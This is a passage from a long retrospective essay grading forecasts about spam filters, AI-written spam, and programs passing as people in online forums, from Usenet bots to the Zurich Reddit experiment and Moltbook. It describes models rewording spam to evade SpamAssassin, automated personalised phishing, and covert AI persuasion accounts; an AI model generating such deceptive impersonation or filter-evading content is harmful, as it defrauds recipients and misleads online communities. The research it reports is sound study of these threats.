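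Litspam could also damage a filter after the filter caught it. Suppose "laughed" appears in 5 of 500 wanted messages and 1 of 1,000 spams, which gives it a spam probability of 0.09. If litspam raises the second count to 20 in 1,000, the probability becomes 0.67, and a friend's message containing the word is more likely to be marked as spam. Frequent retraining on new mail limits the harm.

### Who was expected to win?

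Graham expected the filters to win because they would make spam unprofitable. One spammer charged $22,000 to send an advertisement to 250 million addresses. If filters cut the number of responses by a factor of 100, Graham reasoned, the same mailing would be worth $220, which would probably not cover the cost of sending it. Spammers sent him about 45 emails a day, and one a week got past his filter. He wrote that "spammers would give up sending it" if everyone's filter worked that well.

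He gave no date, so the forecast is too vague to grade, but its condition has since come true for very many people. If someone is sent 45 spams a day and sees one a week, about 1 in 315 gets through. Gmail, Google's email service, stops more than 99.9% of spam and other malicious mail, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these messages get through. Spammers still target Gmail's users. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, the service blocks nearly 10 million spam emails every minute, or about 14 billion a day.

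Graham's reasoning was weakest on costs. In his *Plan for Spam FAQ*, he argued that spammers wouldn't simply send more because they "already operate at capacity". They soon gained far more capacity, as criminals infected home computers with software that let them control the machines remotely, then rented the machines to spammers, in one case for $3 a month each. Newitz, in *The Meaning of Spam*, describes getting about 20,000 spams a day, more than the filter in a desktop mail program could handle. Spammers also found ways to earn more from each reply. Brunton explains that filters and new laws drove out people who sold things openly, and those who remained turned to fraud and stolen passwords, where one victim could be worth thousands of dollars.

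Graham had also warned that spammers would keep writing to everyone if the perhaps 15 people in a million who responded to spam had bad filters or went looking in their junk folders. That may be part of the explanation too. His fallback forecast, that filters would at least reduce the spam people saw, was correct.

John Graham-Cumming, a programmer who had written a filter, expected a longer fight. In October 2003 Boing Boing quoted his prediction of "an enormous drop in HTML spam", more "text-based and chatty spam", and a rising volume as spammers sent many variants of each message. He was right about the volume. The filtering company Brightmail put spam at about 60% of email in January 2004, according to Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*. Seltzer's *The Spammers Strike Back* later cited a figure of 91% from another filtering company, Postini, and Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill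 Gates was wrong* reported Microsoft's figure of 97%. These companies measured different streams of mail, but spam's share clearly rose.

Graham-Cumming's predictions about style were less accurate. HTML tricks were still spreading at Hotmail in 2004. Since at least 2002, some spammers had also been putting the whole advertisement into a picture, which a word filter cannot read. This later became much more common, and two security companies told Fox News that such messages had gone from 1% to 15% of spam within a year. Some spam did become chatty, posing as a note from a half-forgotten friend. But when Malayter suggested that his nonsense messages were the friendly, generic spam that Graham had also predicted, Peters (2003) pointed out that Graham had expected chatty messages, "not reams of nonsense".

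Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, made the boldest forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2004. "Two years from now, spam will be solved," he said, as CBS News' *Gates* reported. He described three methods. One would require the sender to solve a puzzle that only a person could solve. Another would require the sender's computer to do a calculation that was trivial for one message but took far too much computing time for millions. The third, which he expected to dominate in the long run, would let recipients charge strangers for unwanted messages.

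Gates missed his deadline. In CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, from January 2006, the head of technology at an email security company said anyone could confirm this by looking in their inbox. A Microsoft spokesman had made a softer prediction in 2004, that spam would be "almost an afterthought" within a couple of years. For many users that was roughly true by 2007, though late, because filters had reduced spam to an annoyance. Charging for email never caught on because it was useful only if widely adopted, and few people had a reason to adopt it first. Gates was closer to being right when he said the solution depended on identifying the sender.

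In 2007 Hayes set out three possible futures. Spam might destroy email, filters might make spam unprofitable, or the two might coexist, with spam as "a low-grade fever". He favoured coexistence but gave no date. His description fits 2026 better than any of the others. The security company Kaspersky (2026) found that 44.99% of the world's email in 2025 was spam. If a filter stops 99.9% of that spam, a user gets about one spam message for every 1,200 wanted ones.

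### Judging the sender

Word filters did not achieve this alone. In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (2022), Neil Kumaran of Google lists some of the signals Gmail uses: the numeric internet address of the sending computer, the domain (the part of an email address after the @), whether the sender has proved its identity, and what users do with the message. A program can check all of these without reading the text.

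The internet address was the first of these signals to be widely used. Spammers can keep rewriting a message, but the receiving computer can identify the address connecting to it and refuse mail from any that has sent spam before. Most lists of bad addresses were updated hourly, which was too slow to stop some spammers, who sent tens of millions of messages within the hour and then moved to another address.

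Domains last longer, but anyone can type a bank's name in the "From" line of an email. Three standards now deal with this. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the computers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending computer adds a cryptographic signature. DMARC checks that the domain verified by one of these methods matches the one in the "From" line, and lets the owner specify what should happen to messages that fail. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, put DMARC on its formal standards track in May 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026).

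Proving who sent a message doesn't show that the sender is honest. When Microsoft released an early system of this kind in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, registering new domains and truthfully proving that they owned them. Proof of identity helps when it is combined with a record of past behaviour, because a spammer can no longer use the bank's good reputation and a new domain has no reputation of its own.

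Users supply much of that record. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good. Gmail counts how often people report messages as spam. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to keep the rate of spam reports below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Adding innocent text to spam, such as a page of Dickens, does not lower that rate. People still read the messages, and the judgments of a few help filter everyone else's mail.

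Google has also begun requiring senders to prove their identity through some form of authentication. The number of unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received then fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Since November 2025, Google has been rejecting more of the bulk mail that breaks the rules. Filters still analyse text as well, and a decade after Graham's essay, Brunton found that the large email services were using heavily modified versions of the naive method.

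Graham had foreseen part of this. In December 2002 he wrote that filtering would ultimately depend on links and headers, and proposed a shared server where everyone's filters could report the domains they found in spam. He thought spammers would be left with a few harmless words and a link to a website no filter had seen before.

Some spammers now get around the identity checks by having a trusted company send the message for them. Securelist's *Spam and phishing reports* describes fraudsters in 2025 who created surveys in Google Forms, put their pitch in the description and entered the victim's address as the respondent's, so that Google emailed the victim. Others opened OpenAI accounts, typed a link or phone number as their organisation's name, and invited strangers to join. OpenAI sent the invitations, so checking the sender revealed nothing wrong, and the only suspicious part was the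 short text in the name field.

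## Did the spam war produce artificial intelligence, as some predicted?

In early 2004, while Bill Gates was promising an end to spam, a few writers suggested that the contest between spammers and filters would produce artificial intelligence. Larry O'Brien explained how in a blog post that February, *Spam Will Lead To Artificial Intelligence*. Because filters counted single words, spammers had begun to pad their messages with text from Markov chains, which pick each word at random according to how often it followed the previous word or two in a sample of real writing. O'Brien expected filters to respond by analysing the grammar of each sentence. Spammers would then write better sentence generators, filters would get better at judging context, and the two sides would "co-evolve machine intelligence".

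O'Brien was at least half joking, since the post ends with the machine sending a robot assassin back in time to kill Thomas Bayes, whose theorem the filters used. Even so, a Markov chain is a very small language model. GPT-3 works on the same principle but uses up to about 1,500 earlier words instead of one or two. Spammers already had a primitive version of the right technology, but they had little reason to improve it because the padding only had to confuse a filter.

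Newspapers and websites discussed similar ideas. In January, The New York Times' *That Gibberish in Your In-Box May Be Good News* (2004) compared spammers to organisms that keep producing random mutations. In August, Techdirt's *Small Step For Spam, Giant Leap For AI?* (2004) discussed the suggestion that the contest could advance AI because spam was a sort of Turing test. It joked that the solution to spam might be just ten years away, "because everyone knows AI is always ten years from ...". A week later, Techdirt's *Anti-Spam Spammers Leading The Way To Better AI* (2004) noted that the *New York Times* was now asking the same question.

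O'Brien had started from an article about CAPTCHAs, the puzzles, such as reading distorted letters, that websites use to keep out automated programs. Their designers chose tasks that programs could not yet do. *The Email Killer* (2008), another blog post, quotes their creator Luis von Ahn as saying that the tests are based on "open problems in artificial intelligence". A spammer whose program passed such a test would therefore have solved one of these problems. But the problem could be narrow, since a program can learn to read distorted letters without learning what any sentence means. Spammers could also pay people to type the letters.

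The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow imagined a different mechanism in *Pester power* (2008), a short story for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. In the story, a student named Annalisa Mor controls a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Her messages come from many slightly different programs that try to pass as people in email or chat. Each program reports how long it lasted before someone deleted or blocked it, and the longest-lasting ones become parents of the next generation. Mor reasons that computing is cheap but human judgement is expensive, so she makes everyone with an inbox judge her programs for free.

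Such breeding would be very slow. If someone deletes a hundred-word message, the breeder learns that the message failed but not which words gave it away. A language model trained on a hundred words of real text gets a correction at every word. The first generations of programs would also write so badly that people would delete nearly all of their messages immediately, leaving little difference between better and worse programs to select on.

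### Stross's Spamularity

Charles Stross, a British science fiction writer, turned the idea into a forecast in a blog post of 22 December 2010. The linguist Mark Liberman quoted it at length the next day in Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity*. Stross asked where AI would first emerge, supposing that it was possible and that Vinge's idea of the singularity was plausible. His answer was spam. He called the result the "Spamularity", a future in which online discussion is "dominated by parasitic viral payloads pretending to be meat", "meat" being people. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

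1. Spammers are trying to write software that can pass a Turing test.
2. The authors of filters are trying to write software that can administer one.
3. Each side has a strong incentive to beat the other.
4. Contests of this kind, like those between predators and prey, improve both sides.
5. So if software can master language at all, this contest will lead to software that does.

In Stross's novel *Rule 34*, which Farrell (2012) discussed in *Nudge Science Fiction II*, the AI is a spam filter that has run out of control.

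### Liberman's reply

Liberman objected that the spam in his email and blog filters was not getting any harder to recognise, but he left aside whether AI was possible. He thought badly paid people in internet cafés had typed some of the spam. Programs had clearly produced the rest, and it was no better. One comment from a recent flood began "hi everyone, my kinfolk is frank and i virtuous poorness to say", and later praised a "fantabulous journal billet".

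The original was evidently something like "my name is Frank and I just want to say that this is an excellent blog post". A program had replaced words with synonyms without checking which meaning fitted. It changed "just" to "virtuous" here, and in another comment it changed "just" to "upright" and "Frank" to "frankfurter". Bar-Hillel had illustrated this problem with the word "pen" fifty years before, and the spammers had not tried to solve it.

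Liberman wrote that he would have given this program a C "out of pity" if a student had submitted it in an undergraduate AI class twenty years earlier. Spammers' programs were not even as good as SCIgen, a program then five years old that generates fake computer science papers. He suspected that the economics of spam rewarded "propagation rate much more strongly than payload quality", and that the kinds of quality spammers worked on had little to do with sounding human.

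Liberman could count only the spam he recognised, and he acknowledged this gap by jokingly asking how anyone could tell if Stross were right. One reader replied that fake Twitter accounts had recently become much harder to spot, partly because they used lines from books as their biographies. Another reader, Dierk, objected that Stross had not said AI had already emerged, so bad spam in 2010 did not refute him. That is fair, but if the spam war was the most likely source of AI, it should have produced some visible progress in the eight years after Graham's essay.

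### Did the premises hold?

The first premise was true of only a few spammers. In *Roar so wildly*, Brunton says that spam now had to get past a filter as well as convince a person, which he calls a twist on Turing's test. But spammers usually used separate text for each, stolen prose for the filter and a sales pitch for the person, and neither required the ability to hold a conversation.

Criminal chatbots came closer. In *Silicon sirens*, Nowak (2012) describes being fooled by "Jen", a program on a social networking site that asked for career advice and later suggested going to a baseball game. According to the article's introduction, such programs were passing the Turing test every day. But their test was much easier than Turing's, because the victims did not know they were judging anything and had no real person to compare the program with.

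The second premise is the weakest. A spam filter separates wanted messages from unwanted ones, which is a different task from separating people from programs. People want the receipts and bank alerts that programs send them, but not scams, even those typed by hand. One of Liberman's commenters, swami, thought that most filters looked for drug names, disguised links, false headers and large numbers of identical emails, so good English would not fool them. Filters later relied even more on the sender's identity and record. Filtering therefore gave spammers much less reason to write like people than Stross assumed.

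Each side gained by beating the other, as the third premise says, but better writing was an expensive way for spammers to do it. A commenter using the name William Ockham compared spam to fish, which lay so many eggs that a few young survive, however stupid they are. Others used the biologists' term for such species, r-strategists, as opposed to K-strategists, which have few offspring and invest heavily in each. The prices of the time support the comparison. Brunton mentions a client who pays $100 for a million messages, or a hundredth of a cent each. Suppose better writing would double the number of replies but cost one cent per message. The spammer would pay about 100 times as much for twice the replies. Sending twice as many messages would achieve the same for only twice the price.

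Another commenter replied to the fourth premise that real arms races often stall, or end when one side wins easily, as happened to cavalry. Spammers improved, but mostly at sending. Brunton describes the Storm botnet, which automatically varied the wording of each message and used special email accounts to test whether new templates could get past filters. This resembles Doctorow's breeding program, except that people still designed the templates and the rules for varying them.

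A commenter called Barry thought the main flaw in the argument was that people were inventing the new tricks on both sides, and programs only carried them out. For the contest to lead to a singularity, an AI system would have to invent new spamming techniques by itself. He thought this was so difficult that AI researchers would probably manage it before spammers did.

The spam war did contribute something to AI. Most filters used machine learning, and spammers trying to evade them exposed weaknesses in its methods, which researchers then worked on. But this did very little to help programs understand what sentences mean.

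### Spammers adopted AI after others had built it

Language models came from research on text prediction, which engineers had long used in speech recognition and translation. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and tested it mainly on translation. OpenAI and other laboratories then trained ever larger models on web pages and books. Spammers had no significant part in this work.

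In April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, *AI is going to totally change the game for email spammers* (Licato, 2023) was still mostly about what spammers *could* do with such models. Criminals soon had their own services, but these used other people's technology. *Malla* (2024), a study of such services, links Evil-GPT to OpenAI's model Davinci-003 and WolfGPT to Davinci-002.

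Two of the less well-known forecasts correctly placed advances in AI before their use in spam. *The Email Killer* warned in 2008 that AI researchers might succeed in imitating people and so break the tests that kept spam out. In the cartoon *AI spam*, published nine months before Stross's post, Scott (2010) joked that once true AI existed, spammers would have it too. Spam would then be indistinguishable from human writing, and the best possible filter would do nothing. That conclusion about filters does not follow, because a filter can still judge who sent a message even when it can't tell spam from the text.

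### How much spam do models write, and does it work?

The best measurement comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran three programs for detecting model-written text on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a particular email, but people almost certainly wrote those sent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The researchers calibrated the programs on these older emails and on others they generated themselves.

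They conservatively estimate that by April 2025 models were generating at least 51% of the spam. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. Because the sample contains only emails that Barracuda detected, the figures don't measure how much of what attackers send gets through.

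Most AI-written spam is not very ambitious. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the model-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than the others, but were no more or less urgent. Attackers also seemed to be generating several wordings of the same message to see which worked best. They use language models largely as a better version of the word-substitution program that turned "Frank" into "frankfurter".

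Rewording spam works well against some filters. When researchers had a language model modify spam emails, the widely used filter SpamAssassin classified up to 73.7% of them as legitimate, compared with at most 0.4% when they replaced words using a dictionary. Models can also vary the wording from one email to the next. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), two emails written by the same model to the same person typically shared only 20–23% of their combined vocabulary.

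Other filters did better. In the tests reported in *Malla*, two models without safety restrictions wrote readable phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, but none of the emails got past the detector OOPSpam. Language models can also filter email. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify 381 emails. It got 97.25% of them right and never mistook a legitimate email for phishing, but 381 emails are too few to show whether it could match the 0.03% error rate reported for Graham's filter.

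*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models fool people by sending phishing emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For the personalised emails, a program searched the web for each address, and language models summarised what it found, chose a plausible sender and wrote the message. A security researcher wrote 100 others by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The university exempted all the emails from its spam filter, so the experiment tested only the employees, not the filter.

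| Email | Written by | Delivered | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text for everyone | Person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Same text for everyone | Model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised | Model | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised | Person | 99 | 24.2% |

Personalisation increased clicks, but having a model write the generic email made little difference. The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of personalisation, because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the web search had found nothing. Among employees about whom it had found something, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails, depending on the group. The person also clearly outperformed the models, which were fairly small ones that an attacker could run privately. Heiding and colleagues found no such gap in an experiment with 101 participants. In their study, 54% clicked on emails from a fully automated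 system, the same share as for emails from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails.

The models' main advantage is their price. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of a personalised email at about $0.03, or roughly 30 cents per click, while their human writer needed about 29 minutes of work for each one. Three cents is still 300 times the bulk price Brunton mentions, so Liberman's point about spreading remains true of cheap advertising. It is much less true of fraud, where a single reply is worth far more. In *the future of comments is lies i guess*, Kyle Kingsbury, a programmer who blogs as aphyr, explains that attackers used to save carefully researched messages for valuable targets because such messages took so much human work. Kingsbury has also noticed a new kind of blog comment spam, probably written by models.

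### Grading the Spamularity

Stross was wrong about how AI would arise. AI that could use language came from laboratories trying to predict and translate text, and it would very probably have come without spam.

Stross was partly right about where things would end up. Programs can now pass for people in conversation, and they write about half of all spam, if Barracuda's sample is typical. But spam does not dominate email. Its share of messages has roughly halved since Stross wrote, and filters hide most of it. Stross seems to regard the forecast as fulfilled. In an undated post in *LLMs are spam generators*, cstross declared, "We have hit the spamularity." A user called ViennaMike replied that the models are also useful for summarising, research and programming, so nobody can reasonably claim they produce only spam. ViennaMike is right, and the forecast missed these uses too, since it described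 machines that master language and use it mainly to deceive.

Stross gave no date, saying only that the arms race was in its "early days", so the forecast as a whole is too vague to grade. Someone who read it in 2010 and believed it would not have known whether to expect convincing spam in five years or fifty.

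## When were programs expected to join online discussions unnoticed, and when did they?

Stross expected programs posing as people to dominate online discussion. Programs had been posting on their own in discussions since the 1980s, and a few readers may have mistaken one of them for a person, but these early programs could not understand what anyone else wrote. Programs that replied to other people's posts and passed for people appeared in 2020, less than two years after OpenAI had warned about them.

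### Two regulars on Usenet

In 1984 a program at Bell Labs was posting messages under the name Mark V. Shaney, a pun on "Markov chain". It posted in net.singles, a group for single people on Usenet, a network of text discussions older than the web. Rob Pike designed the program, and Bruce Ellis and Don Mitchell wrote the code. Pike had earlier invented a character for another group and typed its messages himself, which turned out to be too much work.

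The program read the group's posts and listed every sequence of three words. Suppose the posts included "I would like a date", "I would rather stay home" and "my brother eats like a horse". Starting from "I would", the program finds that "like" and "rather" each followed once, and picks one at random. If it picks "like", it looks up "would like", which was followed only by "a". It then looks up "like a", which came before "date" in one post and "horse" in another, so half the time it writes "I would like a horse". Nobody wrote that sentence, but every three-word piece of it comes from a real post. Because the program chose each word based only on the previous two, its phrases sounded natural but its paragraphs wandered. One of its sentences was "I spent an interesting evening recently with a grain of salt."

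Some readers suspected satire, and others demanded that someone pull the plug. A few may have thought Mark was a disturbed man looking for company. Pike (2025), in *Mark V Shaney*, recalls that when members of the group arranged a dinner at a conference, someone asked whether Mark was attending and would like to join them. By 1989 the idea of a program passing as a person online was familiar enough to spoof. 629mtc (1989), in *Apology for "Bill Wolfe"*, told a Usenet group that one of its regulars was an AI program that had got loose in "Turing Test Mode". WOLFE supposedly stood for "We Often Let It Fool Everybody".

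In early 1994, an account signed "Serdar Argic" answered messages that mentioned Turkey with long texts denying the Armenian genocide. It averaged more than 100 posts a day and made tens of thousands in all. Most observers concluded that a program was searching for keywords and replying with stored text, partly because the account also answered people who had mentioned a Thanksgiving turkey. Occasionally a post replied to a specific point, so a person probably stepped in. The posts stopped that April, when an internet provider cut off the system they came through. Argic was far less convincing in conversation than a person would have been, but it disrupted many more discussions than Mark V. Shaney did.

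### A comic strip and a withheld model

xkcd's *Constructive*, a comic strip of October 2010, imagined a much more capable agent. A website designer in the strip makes newcomers rate other people's comments as constructive or not, then write comments for others to rate. A friend asks what will happen when spammers train programs to write helpful comments. For the designer, that would be complete success.

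Readers of Language Log's *Just add "intelligent" and "informed" …* (2010) objected to the joke on the grounds that spammers could have their programs rate one another's comments, and that crowds often approve of wrong answers. A reader called Sili thought the point was that anyone who had built such programs would have "created proper AI". Such programs seemed a long way off, since two months later Language Log was still getting comment spam that mixed up "just" and "virtuous".

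A spammer may need a helpful comment only to get into a discussion, whereas the strip treats the comment as the spammer's final product. In *AI spam messages on the rise!*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, a user describes programs posting "helpful-looking" answers that mostly did not help. The answers contained spam links, some of which were added later by editing the post.

OpenAI gave the first serious warning in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 could write a page or more of fairly coherent text, and OpenAI thought people could use such a model to impersonate others online and to automate spam and abusive or faked posts on social media. So it withheld the model and released a much smaller version. OpenAI gave no date or probability, but its decision to withhold the model suggests that it thought the danger was close.

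A day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) estimated that training a copy of GPT-2 would cost roughly $53,000. GPT-2 was about ten times the size of its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so a copy would need eighty processors for about a month, at $7.34 an hour for every eight. Mistakes might double the cost. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, was sure that people would use them maliciously. He considered a foreign government the most likely culprit, and a government could easily afford $100,000.

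OpenAI released the full model that November. Before then, its staff watched online communities for signs of misuse, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). They saw people talking about using GPT-2 for spam but found no sign that anyone was writing the code, and concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was not as immediate as they had thought. They could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals, which is hard to observe.

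Solaiman and colleagues also forecast that as models improved, their output would match human writing so closely that nobody could rely on the text to identify it. They expected websites to depend more on metadata, such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

Their own detector shows why this mattered even in 2019. It was right about 95% of the time on test sets in which half the texts came from GPT-2. But if a forum got 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by programs, and the detector was wrong about 5% of each kind, it would catch 95 machine posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones. About five in six of the flagged posts would then be by people. The detector was also less accurate on short posts, passing 90% only at about 70 words.

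### Experiments on people who had not been told

Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, ran the first good test in October 2019. He had noticed how much effort advocacy groups put into the public comments that US agencies must consider before certain decisions, and he told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that he wanted the agencies to understand the risk. The Federal Communications Commission had already received fake comments in 2017, when simple search-and-replace programs wrote more than 21 million of the 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality. One template had eight slots with three interchangeable phrases for each, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions of a sentence, and analysts could spot the pattern afterwards.

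In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss ran his own test with the smallest version of GPT-2, the one OpenAI had been willing to release immediately. He took 18,896 comments on other states' plans to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, replaced the states' names with "Idaho", and trained the model further on them. The model then produced 179,034 comments on Idaho's plan. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the best 1,001, which a second program submitted to the official website at random intervals over four days. The site blocked his laptop after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt. His comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the agency received.

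Weiss then paid people online to judge a sample of the machine-written comments mixed with comments written by people. The 108 who had passed a screening test were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. He withdrew the machine-written comments and told the agency which ones they were. He had discarded about half of the generated comments he read, so the result applies to selected text. But skimming 2,082 comments to choose 1,001 is much faster than writing 1,001. Some of the comments also contained made-up experience, such as 35 years as a social worker in Idaho. Agencies are supposed to weigh evidence rather than count votes, so even a few false accounts could mislead them.

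A year later, in the autumn of 2020, GPT-3 was answering questions on r/AskReddit, a 30-million-user section of the discussion site Reddit, with nobody selecting the text. It posted as thegentlemetre for more than a week, often once a minute. According to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), its most popular post was a story about a colony of people living in elevator shafts. Its answer to a question for people who had once been suicidal credited its parents and teachers with keeping it alive, and got 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies.

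The account's speed gave it away. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* quotes a user who wondered how anyone could post "so many large, deep posts so rapidly". Philip Winston, a software engineer, thought the style resembled GPT-3's. Another user recognised the format of Philosopher AI, an app built on GPT-3, whose label "Phil. AI:" was still in one of the posts. The app's developer confirmed that the posts came from the app and cut off access, and the posts stopped. The account might have lasted much longer if its operator had posted more slowly and removed the label.

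In 2022 Yannic Kilcher trained a model on posts from the message board 4chan and let it post there. Fortune (2022) reported that nine of his bots made 15,000 posts in 24 hours and that many readers thought a person had written them. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused him of experimenting on people without consent or oversight.

Three years later, a university faced the same accusation. On r/changemyview, another section of Reddit, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. In April 2025 its moderators announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had used language models to write about 1,700 comments and had posted them there over several months under invented identities. The researchers compared three methods. The first gave the model only the user's post.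 The second added guesses about the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the user's earlier posts. For the third, they trained a model on comments that had won deltas.

According to the researchers' draft paper, the three methods won deltas 17%, 18% and 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for ordinary users. Personal information therefore made little difference. The comparison with people is less reliable, because the human figure includes careless comments and the programs could invent biographies to suit their arguments. According to the draft, no user had said they suspected AI was writing the comments. That is impressive over four months, although the forum's rules discourage users from accusing one another of arguing in bad faith.

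Some accounts caused particular anger by posing as a male victim of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The moderators objected that their members had come to talk to people, that the forum required users to disclose AI-written comments, and that nobody had agreed to take part. The researchers had falsely stated in their instructions to the models that the users had given informed consent. They had also added the personalised arguments without returning to the university's ethics committee.

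The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible, that the question was important, and that one of them had checked every comment before posting it. The first point is true only of experiments on live discussions. OpenAI had already tested how persuasive its models were by having them reply to old posts from the same forum and showing the replies to people who knew they were in a study. Such a test is weaker evidence of whether an agent would go unnoticed, but it does not deceive people who came to the forum for help. The university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

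### Moltbook, where the agents were supposed to be alone

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post while people watched. Within days it had about 1.5 million registered agents. Widely shared posts showed them founding a religion, complaining about their owners and discussing how to talk in private. Some observers took this as a sign that machines were forming a society.

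On Moltbook, people could pass for programs, the reverse of the usual worry about online forums. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and saw that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, or 88 each on average. The site did not check whether an agent was a program, so anyone who knew the right command could post directly. Owners who used real agents wrote the agents' personality descriptions and could tell them what to post about.

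Ning Li estimated the extent of this steering in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). The most common agent software made each agent visit the site at regular intervals, so an account that posted irregularly probably had a person prompting it. By this measure, more of the active accounts were influenced by people than ran on their own, and none of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. But timing is indirect evidence, because an owner may suggest a topic and leave the wording to the agent, and a program can post irregularly by design, as Weiss's did. Moltbook showed that agents can fill a forum with fluent posts and replies, but the posts that alarmed people are weak evidence of what agents would discuss if left alone.

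### Can moderators still tell?

Judges in a controlled Turing test know that one of their two partners is a program, but moderators of online discussions don't know whether any participant is. If they guess wrong, they may ban a real person.

Courtland Allen, who founded Indie Hackers, a forum for people starting small businesses, noticed the change in 2023. In Indie Hackers' *Courtland Allen on AI spam bots and the future of social platforms*, he said that within a few months, bland comments written by language models had replaced advertisements for Viagra and hacked bank accounts. GPT-4 caught almost all of the old spam but was terrible at catching the new kind, because a model that has learned what human writing looks like can also imitate it.

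Administrators of forums that use Discourse software had similar trouble. One wrote in *Are you experiencing AI based spam?* that AI-written replies increased after the forum made it harder for new accounts to start topics, apparently because the accounts were building a reputation first. Some of the accounts had been created long before and left unused. Some posts looked so human that two people had to check them. Another administrator identified a suspicious user from the account's record, which showed eight minutes of reading and six comments.

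Kyle Kingsbury, the programmer who had noticed machine-written blog comments, also helps to run a social media server for about 600 gay and queer leather enthusiasts. New members must describe their connection to the community in a sentence or two, a requirement that had kept out nearly all spammers for almost six years. In 2025 an applicant mentioned the right interests and values. Kingsbury thought the application sounded slightly like a language model, but approved it because some real people's applications did too. A few hours later the account posted an advertisement for a report on graphene batteries. Moderators of other small servers had also received applications tailored to their communities, and could link them only because the spammer had used the same account name, "mrfr", each time.

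In all these cases the text was weak evidence, and the moderators learned more from speed, reading time or a repeated name. Solaiman and colleagues had forecast this, and email filters came to work the same way. But an email service can judge a sender by the reactions of millions of recipients, while a small forum may see a new account only once. Allen preferred to screen people before they joined. Indie Hackers had required invitations for most of 2022 and had almost no spam, but it dropped the requirement because its owner at the time, the payments company Stripe, wanted the site to grow.

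### Fluency, deception and harm

Almost none of the forecasts had a date, so most are too vague to grade strictly. They can still be compared by what they predicted.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xkcd, 2010 | Fluency: programs write constructive comments | Happened, though spammers often use such comments as bait |
| OpenAI, February 2019 | Deception: people use models to impersonate others and fake posts | Happened by 2020 |
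| Solaiman and colleagues, 2019 | Deception: the text alone stops giving programs away | Largely happened |
| Howard, 2019 | Harm: models become a powerful tool for influencing public discussion | People use them for this, with little proven effect |
| Allen, 2023 | Harm: sites that fail to fight machine posts may lose users' trust and collapse | Happened to few sites so far |
| Kingsbury, 2025 | Harm: small forums become unworkable in perhaps five or ten years | Still open until 2035 |

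Allen reasoned that readers who cannot tell whether one comment is genuine start to doubt the rest, then stop taking part, which makes the site less useful to everyone else. The nearest example is Digg, a link-sharing site that reopened to the public in January 2026 and closed two months later. Its head, Justin Mezzell, blamed automated accounts, among other things. But Digg was new and had few loyal users, and larger forums have survived.

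The evidence for mass persuasion is weaker. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its models. They were run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and OpenAI said none had gained much of an audience. But it could assess only the campaigns it caught, and it had an interest in finding that they reached few people.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) has since measured the effect on opinions directly, in an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

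This does not contradict the Zurich figures. On r/changemyview the programs hid who was arguing, but the users had asked for arguments and knew they were getting them, much like the people in the open conversation. Programs that hid their identity could evidently still be quite persuasive, while a chatbot that hid its aim achieved very little. However, a forum agent's operator can run a thousand accounts that all seem to agree, and an eight-week conversation with a single chatbot cannot show whether such a false majority changes people's minds.

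## By which tests, and when, did machines come to understand text?

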